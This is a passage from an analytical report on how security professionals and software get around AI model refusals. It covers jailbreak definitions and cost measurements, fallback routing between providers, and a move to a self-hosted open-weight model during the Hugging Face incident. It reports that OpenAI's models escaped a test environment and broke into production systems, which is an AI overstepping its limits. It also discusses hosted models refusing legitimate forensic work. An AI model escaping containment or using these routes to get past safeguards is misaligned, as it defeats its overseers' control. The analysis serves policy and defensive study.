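A jailbreak is easier to identify if it is defined by the form of the request. It is then a disguised request, in which the user lies about its purpose or conceals what they are asking for. Neither case would count, because both teams asked for what they wanted in plain language. Moussouris's position is close to this. But dangerous requests can also be plain. Someone who checked any single request from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign might have found no disguise.

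The third possibility is to judge by the result, meaning whether the model gave something that its safeguards should withhold. The definition by Wang and colleagues, given earlier, does this. For Fable 5, the verdict depends on what the model is compared with, because its filter was supposed to block the response it gave, but weaker models gave the same response freely.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge of its own model, considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by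 the end of June to be minor.

Anthropic is also drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the last, since asking for a repair takes little specialist knowledge. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, so two careful people could still rate the same jailbreak differently.

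Judging a rewording by its result makes the most sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but employees don't know the result until the answer arrives. A practical rule for staff would be closer to the definition by form, allowing them to reword a request for authorised work if everything in the new version is true and they keep both versions for review. The ExtraHop team could easily have met that standard. An honest rewording could still, in theory, break Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic counts even an intrusion into the safety margin as a jailbreak and its usage policy bans jailbreaking without permission.

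### What a broadly effective jailbreak costs

The repair request unlocked one kind of task. A jailbreak that works on most requests in a subject is far more useful to an attacker. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has measured how hard such jailbreaks are to find.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The researchers ran the attacks on each company's leading model, using 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they began with small samples of requests and dropped any attack that failed on more than half.

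They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. The term can be misleading, because a jailbreak that qualifies on cyberattack requests may fail completely on biology requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
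| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5. The lowest cost of finding a jailbreak was $24, for Grok in the area of cyberattacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. Anyone who has a jailbreak can reuse it until the provider blocks it.

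The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more reliable for comparing models than as prices. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be vulnerable to untested methods. The counts for the other two models are probably too low, because in a hand-checked sample the automated scoring missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

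Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The objection has some force, since Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but did not check whether the instructions would work. Still, 249 universal jailbreaks are hard to dismiss as minor, because all the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and outside experts had reviewed half of them to remove any with a plausible legitimate use.

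The results are also of limited relevance to professionals because FAR.AI tried to exclude ambiguous requests, which are the kind security staff send. In June, a plain request for a repair was enough to get past a refusal, yet in July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 attacks. Safeguards can be very strong against clearly harmful requests and still be easy to get around on ordinary security work, where the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests is unclear.

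A newer version does not always have better protection. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. An employer that has checked a model's safeguards would need to check them again after an upgrade.

More recent figures, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the chance is 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, it is 1.4% on chemical weapons. These figures can't be used to tell whether Google has improved since July, because one successful attempt is a much lower bar than a universal jailbreak.

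A low rate per attempt can still add up. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If attempts were independent, a 5.7% success rate would give a 69% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, and a 1.4% rate would give about 25%. In practice they are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. The provider may also notice the failures and close the account.

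Another weakness of ranking models only on jailbreaks is that a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. That fits an employer's needs better, although a general index isn't enough to predict how a model will respond to one company's malware analysts.

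### Why published jailbreaks stop working

Jailbreaks posted online tend not to last. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected exact copies to work less well. Providers watch for widely shared prompts and block them. The company that hosts a model can retrain a filter and update it for all users at once without changing the model. Anthropic did this less than three weeks after the Amazon report.

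Providers also look for jailbreaks. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to study them, and it has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit new jailbreaks. Providers can also find working jailbreaks that users post on public forums.

A patch may stop one version of a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues rebuilt jailbreaks in new forms after patches and found that the underlying mechanisms often still worked. Rebuilding a jailbreak takes skill and time, which an employee who copies a prompt from a forum may not have. A prompt that worked last month may fail today, so a team can't rely on it for routine work. If a patch also makes the filter block more harmless requests, as the one in June did, more people who never tried to jailbreak anything will have a reason to look for a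 way around the filter.

All of this depends on the provider putting safeguards in place. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). DeepSeek could still add filters to the version it hosts, but these would not apply to copies people have already downloaded.

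## Taking a refused request to another model

A user who switches models doesn't have to reword the refused request. The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, whose security team switched models during an emergency in July 2026 and publicly described the switch within days.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13 to look for solutions to the test, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

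Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, but nobody there yet knew who was behind it. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team gave AI agents the job of working out the order of these actions, which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and which actions were decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents first ran on leading hosted models. The analysis required sending those models large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget and the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both identify the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

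The team then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The agents rebuilt the timeline in hours. Hugging Face says such work usually takes days, but it is comparing AI agents with its usual methods, which doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was faster or better than Claude would have been. Running the model in house also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. That would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had done the work.

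It is unclear how complete the refusals were. Hugging Face writes that its requests "were blocked", while TechTarget writes that the models "largely refused". Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that they declined to analyse some of the malicious code. None of these accounts includes a count of refusals or how long the team tried before switching models.

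Hugging Face complained that a usage policy had restricted its forensic work while the attacker followed none. But it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that its co-founder Clément Delangue called on X for all defenders to have "more powerful models without restrictions". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in wider access to such models, since open-weight models are a large part of what it hosts.

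On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It also accepted Hugging Face into its vetted access programme and urged other defenders to apply. When reporters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI referred them to this announcement, and Anthropic did not immediately reply. OpenAI's programme may help Hugging Face in the next emergency, but it would not have helped much in this one if the refusals came from Claude, because it has no effect on Anthropic's classifiers.

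### Switching by hand and by software

Hugging Face's team switched models openly and on the company's behalf, but an employee can do much the same alone. The incident responder at the bank copies the question and the script from the refused conversation, pastes them into another company's model, and continues working if it answers. The second model doesn't have the earlier conversation, so the responder has to supply the background again. Unless that model runs on the bank's own machines, a second provider now has the bank's data.

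The responder hasn't disguised anything, so this doesn't look like a jailbreak under the first provider's rules. The second provider's usage policy applies to the new request. Whether the responder has broken the bank's policy depends on whether the bank approved the second model. Surveys of shadow AI, covered in the next section, suggest how often staff use unapproved tools.

Automatic rerouting removes the need to copy and paste. An application sends each request to the first model on an ordered list. If it detects a refusal, it sends the same request and files to the next model, and so on until a model answers or the list runs out. The user may see only the final answer, slightly later than usual.

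Checking for a refusal is harder than it sounds. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, the label marking the block comes in an ordinary response, not an error message, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. A program that watches only for errors would miss it. A refusal written by the model itself may have no label. Software can search for typical refusal phrases, but that method overcounted refusals in the student competition study.

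Anthropic's fallback switches only between Claude models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one interface, lets developers set up fallbacks between models from different companies. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* says the service can try the next model on a developer's list if the first is down, has reached a usage limit or refuses because of content moderation. The example in the documentation lists a Claude model first and MythoMax, a far smaller open-weight model, second.

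According to OpenRouter's reliability guide, this switching is off until a developer supplies a list of models. But the same list covers both outages and refusals, so a developer who only wanted the service to survive an outage may also be sending refused requests to another model.

Security vendors are now adopting similar designs on purpose. In September 2026, TechTarget reported on the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors formed in July. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The alliance proposes keeping the SOC's data and rules separate from the AI models, so that a product can replace a model that refuses without rebuilding everything around it. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says a task could also move to a small specialist model or to conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and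 has no safety training that could make it refuse.

Rerouting a refused request can keep an unsupervised AI agent working. Campbell and colleagues warn that autonomous defensive agents cannot rephrase or retry a refused query as a person would, so one refusal can stop the job. Using several models also has benefits unrelated to refusals. Palo Alto Networks found in its own tests that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A company might buy a multi-model product to find more flaws and get automatic rerouting along with it.

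### The chance that every model refuses

Suppose an application tries *n* models in turn, and model *i* refuses a fraction *p*ᵢ of the requests. A request goes unanswered only if all *n* refuse it. Since that includes the most lenient model, the chance can never be higher than that model's refusal rate:

P(all refuse) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

If the refusals are independent, meaning that a refusal by one model gives no information about the others, the chance is the product of the rates:

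P(all refuse) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The three models in the student competition refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of prompts. Those rates are old and serve only as an illustration. If an application tried each model in turn until one answered, at most 6.6% of requests would go unanswered. If the models refused independently of one another, about 0.13% would go unanswered (0.195 × 0.102 × 0.066), or roughly one request in 760.

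Different models' refusals are unlikely to be independent. Providers prohibit similar things, and models seem to react to the meaning of a request, so if one model treats a question as an attack, another often will too. In ExtraHop's lab exercise, many models refused the same investigation.

Suppose that a fifth of all requests look suspicious and that the three models refuse only requests from that fifth. To keep the same overall refusal rates, they must refuse 97.5%, 51% and 33% of the suspicious requests. If their decisions are independent within that group, all three refuse about 16% of the suspicious requests, or 3.3% of the total, which is 25 times the figure if their decisions were independent across all requests. The share refused by all three reaches its maximum of 6.6% when the two stricter models refuse everything that the most lenient one refuses.

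A user who has just been refused cares about the chance that the remaining models will also refuse. The last column of the table shows this chance for a user who started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strictest of the three.

| How the refusals are related | All three refuse | Both others refuse, once Claude has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| Limited to the same suspicious fifth of requests | 3.3% | 17% |
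| The stricter models refuse everything the most lenient one refuses | 6.6% | 34% |

Correlation between the models' refusals makes switching much less reliable than multiplying their refusal rates suggests. Even in the worst case, though, about two-thirds of the requests Claude refused would get an answer from at least one of the other two models, although the answer might be poor.

The same bound applies to requests that models ought to refuse. If two models refuse 99% of harmful requests and a third refuses only 60%, then all three together can refuse at most 60%, and at least 40% get an answer from at least one model. Correlation between the models' refusals hardly matters here, because with rates this high the share that all three refuse must lie between 58% and 60%. Adding a fourth model as strict as the first two would not help. An organisation that lets staff or software choose freely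 among several models therefore gets roughly the protection of the weakest one, and FAR.AI found in its tests that resistance to jailbreaks varies enormously between leading models.

The lowest refusal rate on the list may be close to zero. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing an exploit over many steps, and the model refused none of them (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Ten tasks are too few to establish a rate of zero, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. In a separate test of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most. Its safeguards therefore seem to depend heavily on the user admitting to bad intentions.

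People disagree about how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums described GLM-5.2 as easy to jailbreak. CAISI, however, found it moderately robust against public jailbreaks. Jailbreak resistance matters less against a determined attacker, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing.

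### How far open-weight models trail

How much switching matters depends on how well the other models can do the task. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, finds that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

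The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, which range from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. The second uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

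UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The ranges also have no active defenders. But the institute may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

A lag of a few months left a large gap in ability because closed models improved a great deal in that time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. A model that matched February's best in June was therefore well behind June's best. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports, for example, that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, reached step 17 of "The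 Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice. The best closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test, did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once it has been given access.

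### Z.ai's temporary restrictions on GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, but held back its weights (the parameters that users download) for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that until then, only selected security partners could use its full hacking abilities, in controlled environments. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons.

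Z.ai delayed publishing the weights until August 25, three days before its own deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology company noze. The licence lets anyone use, modify and resell the model, except that a company that sells access to hosted models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review that Z.ai defines. A bank running the model for its own staff doesn't need a review, and neither does a start-up run by criminals. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control what people do with the model once they have the weights.

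*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks give a developer's partners time to find and fix some flaws, but don't change who can eventually use the model.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on ExploitBench, which uses those same 41 browser flaws to test how far a model gets towards a full exploit.

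| Model | Weights available to download | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 78.0% |

Z.ai reported these figures for its own product, but they are believable because CAISI's independent tests gave similar scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. The label on the last row is less certain. The DeepLearning.AI article attributes the 78.0% to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and that seems more likely for a test that consists entirely of writing exploits.

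The score for Opus 4.8 matters because that model was Fable 5's fallback at launch. If Z.ai's figures are right, a user unhappy with the fallback could, by the end of August, download a model that was better at writing exploits.

### What switching costs

Switching to a less capable model hurts some tasks more than others. Hugging Face needed a model to read logs, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested it and found it on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios. A penetration tester who needs a working exploit for well-protected software would notice the difference much more.

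Hardware is a bigger obstacle than price. At the developers' advertised rates, one full-length run on UK AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those rates are for models that the developers host, and a team using a hosted copy still sends its data to another company. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model of 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the format that CAISI used, the parameters alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory and therefore several data-centre GPUs (the processors that run AI models). Volunteers have made compressed versions that need less memory, usually with some loss of quality. Hugging Face is not a typical victim, because its business is hosting models, and Cisco Talos considers running models of this class in house unrealistic for most security teams because of the computing power,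 staff and money involved.

The organisation then has to trust what it downloads. In April 2026, criminals uploaded malware to Hugging Face's site under the names of popular models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a responder who downloads a copy in a hurry could cause a second incident. Even a genuine copy can be vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text in files or logs that tells an AI agent to do something harmful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack it tried and resisted tailored ones for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the US closed models. Hijacking is a serious risk in incident response because the material under analysis comes from an attacker. Both Hugging Face and SANS, a security training organisation, therefore advise teams to test an open-weight model before they need it, as the section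 on approved routes discusses.

Switching to a self-hosted model also ends the provider's monitoring. According to UK AISI, once a model runs on someone else's machines, its developers can't watch for misuse, add classifiers, ban users or recall downloaded copies. Even an honest bank loses protection this way. If a criminal steals a responder's login and plans an attack through the bank's hosted account, the provider may notice and warn the bank, but nobody outside the bank will notice if the criminal uses the bank's own copy of GLM-5.2. The bank then has to supply its own logs, limits on what an agent can access, and isolated environments for running code. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on this whole system around a model.

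### Whether refusals still protect anyone

Some experts therefore conclude that refusals on hosted models are futile. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are free to download. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argues in AsiaOne's report that safeguards then put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers have models without them. The arithmetic supports this view, because if an attacker can add one model that never refuses to the list, the refusal rates of the others no longer affect the result.

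The opposing view is that refusals still make attacks slower, costlier and less likely to work. An attacker who can't use the best hosted models has to settle for a weaker one. In the summer of 2026, such a model got about halfway through a simulated attack that the best models nearly completed. Running it privately takes expensive hardware or a rented server. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that much of the AI-made malware seen so far isn't very good and that most criminals still lack the skill to use these models at scale.

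Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, accepts that the safeguards create an opening for Chinese competitors, but he argues in AsiaOne's report against removing the safeguards. He wants providers to replace uniform refusals with controlled access to particular abilities.

How much a refusal achieves depends on the task. If a hosted model refuses to explain a script or sort through an attack log, a criminal can use another model, since GLM-5.2 did that work well enough in a real emergency. The harm an answer adds (*H* in the earlier inequality) is therefore close to zero, and the refusal mainly delays honest users who have no other model ready. *H* may be large when the request is for an exploit that open-weight models can't yet build, because that help is hard to get elsewhere.

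The second group of tasks is shrinking. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between June and August without training a new base model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face. A provider that based its filters on the models attackers could download in June would have had good reason to review them by September.

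## Why an organisation-wide policy fails when users can go around it

An employer's acceptable-use policy is meant to cover all its staff and every AI tool they use at work, but a refusal covers only one request to one model. If the bank in the earlier examples relies on refusals instead of its own rules, it lets the model's provider decide part of its policy. It may not realise this until the provider changes a filter or an employee tries a different model.

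### The provider changes the safeguard

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards on coding and later loosened those on biology. The company announced both changes, but an announcement on a provider's website may not reach a bank's compliance team, and it gives the bank no chance to object. Other changes are harder to see, such as the deliberately weakened answers described in Fable 5's first system card or the extra refusals that came with the upgrade to Claude Opus 4.7.

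People complain when the provider tightens a filter and authorised work stops, but probably nobody reports a loosened filter, because people rarely complain about a request that worked. Loosening a filter can remove a restriction the bank never wrote down, so a junior developer who couldn't get an exploit in May might get one in September without any change in the bank's own rules. A written rule that only penetration testers may request exploits would still apply in September, although the bank would need its own way to enforce it.

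### The rule covers only approved tools

Many employers have no rule on using generative AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Only 34% said their organisation had a policy or guidance on using generative AI, and another 6% said their organisation banned it. A further 41% said there was no policy, and 19% didn't know.

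Even a written policy may include few limits on what staff can ask AI to do. A typical one might name an approved assistant and forbid putting client data in any other tool. Only the approved assistant's safeguards then limit which tasks staff can use AI for, and those safeguards don't apply to other models. Staff who can reach several models can get whatever the least strict one allows, as the previous section showed.

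Staff also have to understand the policy. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, reports that some employees were unsure whether they could use sensitive work information with AI tools, and that some asked for tools suitable for it. The study doesn't establish whether the organisation had a relevant policy, but employees who can't tell whether a rule exists have little more guidance than if there were none.

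### Data leaves with the request

A refused request often includes files. The script from the bank's laptop might contain a password, the names of internal servers or a customer's account details. If the responder pastes it into a personal account with another provider, that provider receives all of this under terms the bank never agreed to.

The safeguards that make a model refuse a request assess whether the answer could cause harm. They were not designed to check whether the user has the right to share a file, so a hosted model that refuses to explain a malicious script will still summarise a confidential merger plan.

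Employees often put sensitive material into public AI tools. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 48% of employees who used AI had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 34% of office staff had entered customer data into public tools and 31% had disclosed confidential documents or strategies. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it discovered that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. That account gives no sign that an AI tool had refused them first.

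The cost of such leaks is uncertain, partly because sources disagree about what a widely repeated figure measures. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM study in which organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* gives the same sum as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI. If the first version is right, some of the extra cost may come from generally weaker security at companies where shadow AI is common.

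### The record is split or missing

After an incident, a bank's investigators want to know who asked what, which model answered, what data it received and what the employee did with the answer. If the employee switched to a personal account after the bank's model refused a request, the bank's log ends at the refusal and the second provider holds the rest of the record. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, warns that personal accounts and consumer tools make AI use harder for organisations to see and audit.

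A log that ends at a refusal can be worse than no log, because it looks like evidence that the safeguard worked when the user may have gone on to get the answer from an outside tool. Automatic rerouting can cause a similar problem inside the company if an application saves only the final answer, because an investigator can't see that another model refused the request first.

Public bodies also have legal duties to keep records. Butler (2026) points out in *Shadow AI in government* that freedom of information and record-retention rules were not designed for unapproved AI platforms. An agency can't search or disclose a conversation that exists only in an employee's personal account.

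### From a refusal to a local model

Suppose the bank's responder sends the script to the approved model through the company account. The bank's policy allows this and the gateway logs the request, but the provider's classifier blocks it. The responder has not broken any rules, and all the controls are still in place.

That evening the responder tries again at home, using a personal account with another provider. The bank's data-loss prevention software could have stopped the script only when it left the work laptop. After that, the second provider's safeguards apply, and the bank can't see that provider's logs. The bank's policy still forbids using a personal account for internal data, but the bank can't enforce that rule unless it learns what happened.

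The second model explains half of the script and refuses the rest, so the responder downloads a small open-weight model and runs it on the home computer. This stops further data from going to a provider, but it also means that no provider checks the requests.

| Control | Company account | Personal account at home | Local model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's acceptable-use policy | Applies, and the bank can check compliance | Applies, but the bank may never know | Applies, but the bank may never know |
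| Bank's gateway and logs | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Bank's data-loss prevention | Applies | Applies only when the file leaves the work laptop | Applies only when the file leaves the work laptop |
| Provider's filters and account monitoring | First provider's apply | Second provider's apply | None |
| Model's trained refusals | Apply | Apply | Apply, unless someone has removed them |
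| Law | Applies | Applies | Applies |

By the end, the bank is relying on the responder to follow a rule that nobody checks, and the responder has already broken it to do work the bank wanted done. If the bank had approved the same open-weight model and run it on one of its own servers, it could have kept both the data and the logs.

### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Surveys strongly suggest that unapproved AI use is common, but estimates vary widely, and most of the recent ones come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. PagerDuty sells IT operations software, and a post on its blog, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), advises executives to steer staff towards "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". BlackFog (2026) sells protection against data theft. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* also advertises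 a managed service for devices and security, and Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) promotes the company's own AI for lawyers and accountants.

| Survey | Who took part | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries | AI users who had ever used it at work in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% |
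| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, excluding IT and technology roles | People who had used AI for work and had used tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with more than 500 staff | All respondents who used AI tools at work that their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
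| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Employees using AI outside the IT department's oversight | Up to one third |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields in 62 countries | Professionals using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned | 34% overall, 27% in government |

Much of the variation comes from what each survey counts. PagerDuty's headline applies the 66% to office professionals in general, but according to its text, the figure covers only those who had used AI for work. If 80% of the sample had done so, for example, the share of all respondents would be about 53%, close to BlackFog's result.

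The surveys' wording also affects their figures. PagerDuty counted people who believed they were breaking a rule, including any who had misread it. BlackFog and Thomson Reuters counted tools the employer hadn't approved, which can include tools it has never considered. A person whose manager approved a tool without telling the IT department might be included in Lenovo's figure but not PagerDuty's. The Melbourne figure of 44% includes people who broke a policy only rarely; 31% did so at least sometimes.

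The samples also differ. PagerDuty and Lenovo surveyed staff at large companies, while Thomson Reuters surveyed professions with strict duties of confidentiality. Its lower figure for government comes from Butler, who doesn't say how many respondents worked in that sector.

Surveys with commercial sponsors can still be accurate. Outside research firms ran the PagerDuty and BlackFog surveys, and both companies published their sample sizes. But sponsors usually influence the questions and choose the headline, and two of these headlines overstate the results. Lenovo's headline states that 70% of enterprise AI is uncontrolled, while its text reports that more than 70% of employees use AI weekly and up to a third work beyond IT oversight. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the range from the same research as one fifth to one third.

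The Melbourne study is the strongest of the five because it is by far the largest, academics led it, and it sets out its questions in detail. But it isn't free of commercial interest either, because KPMG sells advice on AI. Its data also date from around 2024, when fewer people used AI at work.

Traffic data avoid the problem of people misremembering or hiding what they do. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports that the security company Netskope found 47% of people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts their companies weren't overseeing. Netskope has a commercial interest in this finding, and the data can't show whether a particular employer had allowed the personal account.

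None of these figures measures how often people circumvent a refusal. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* lists drafting documents, reviewing code and preparing presentations among the usual uses of shadow AI, and safeguards rarely block such tasks. The closest figure is PagerDuty's finding that 44% of office staff had used AI to work around the limitations of approved tools. But a limitation could be a missing feature or a usage cap, and the survey excluded IT and technology staff, who are among the most likely to encounter security refusals. A more useful survey would ask people what they did the last time an AI tool refused a work request, and whether their employer knew.

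### Why people break security rules

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The study found that employees weigh the benefits they expect from complying against the drawbacks. Each person has a limited tolerance for effort that gets in the way of the job, and this limit is the "compliance budget" of the title.

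*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates across tasks. A refusal that delays the responder by two minutes may therefore seem intolerable after a day of password resets and slow connections. Removing some other irritation could also reduce workarounds, even if the AI filter stays the same. The research drew on seventeen interviews, which is enough to suggest this mechanism but not to measure it.

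*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) found that people who break security rules often still care about security. It analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. In 53 of them, employees said security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 employees said they had used unofficial methods in response. Thirteen described using colleagues' accounts because official access took too long. Yet 108 of the 118 said they took active steps to protect the company's information.

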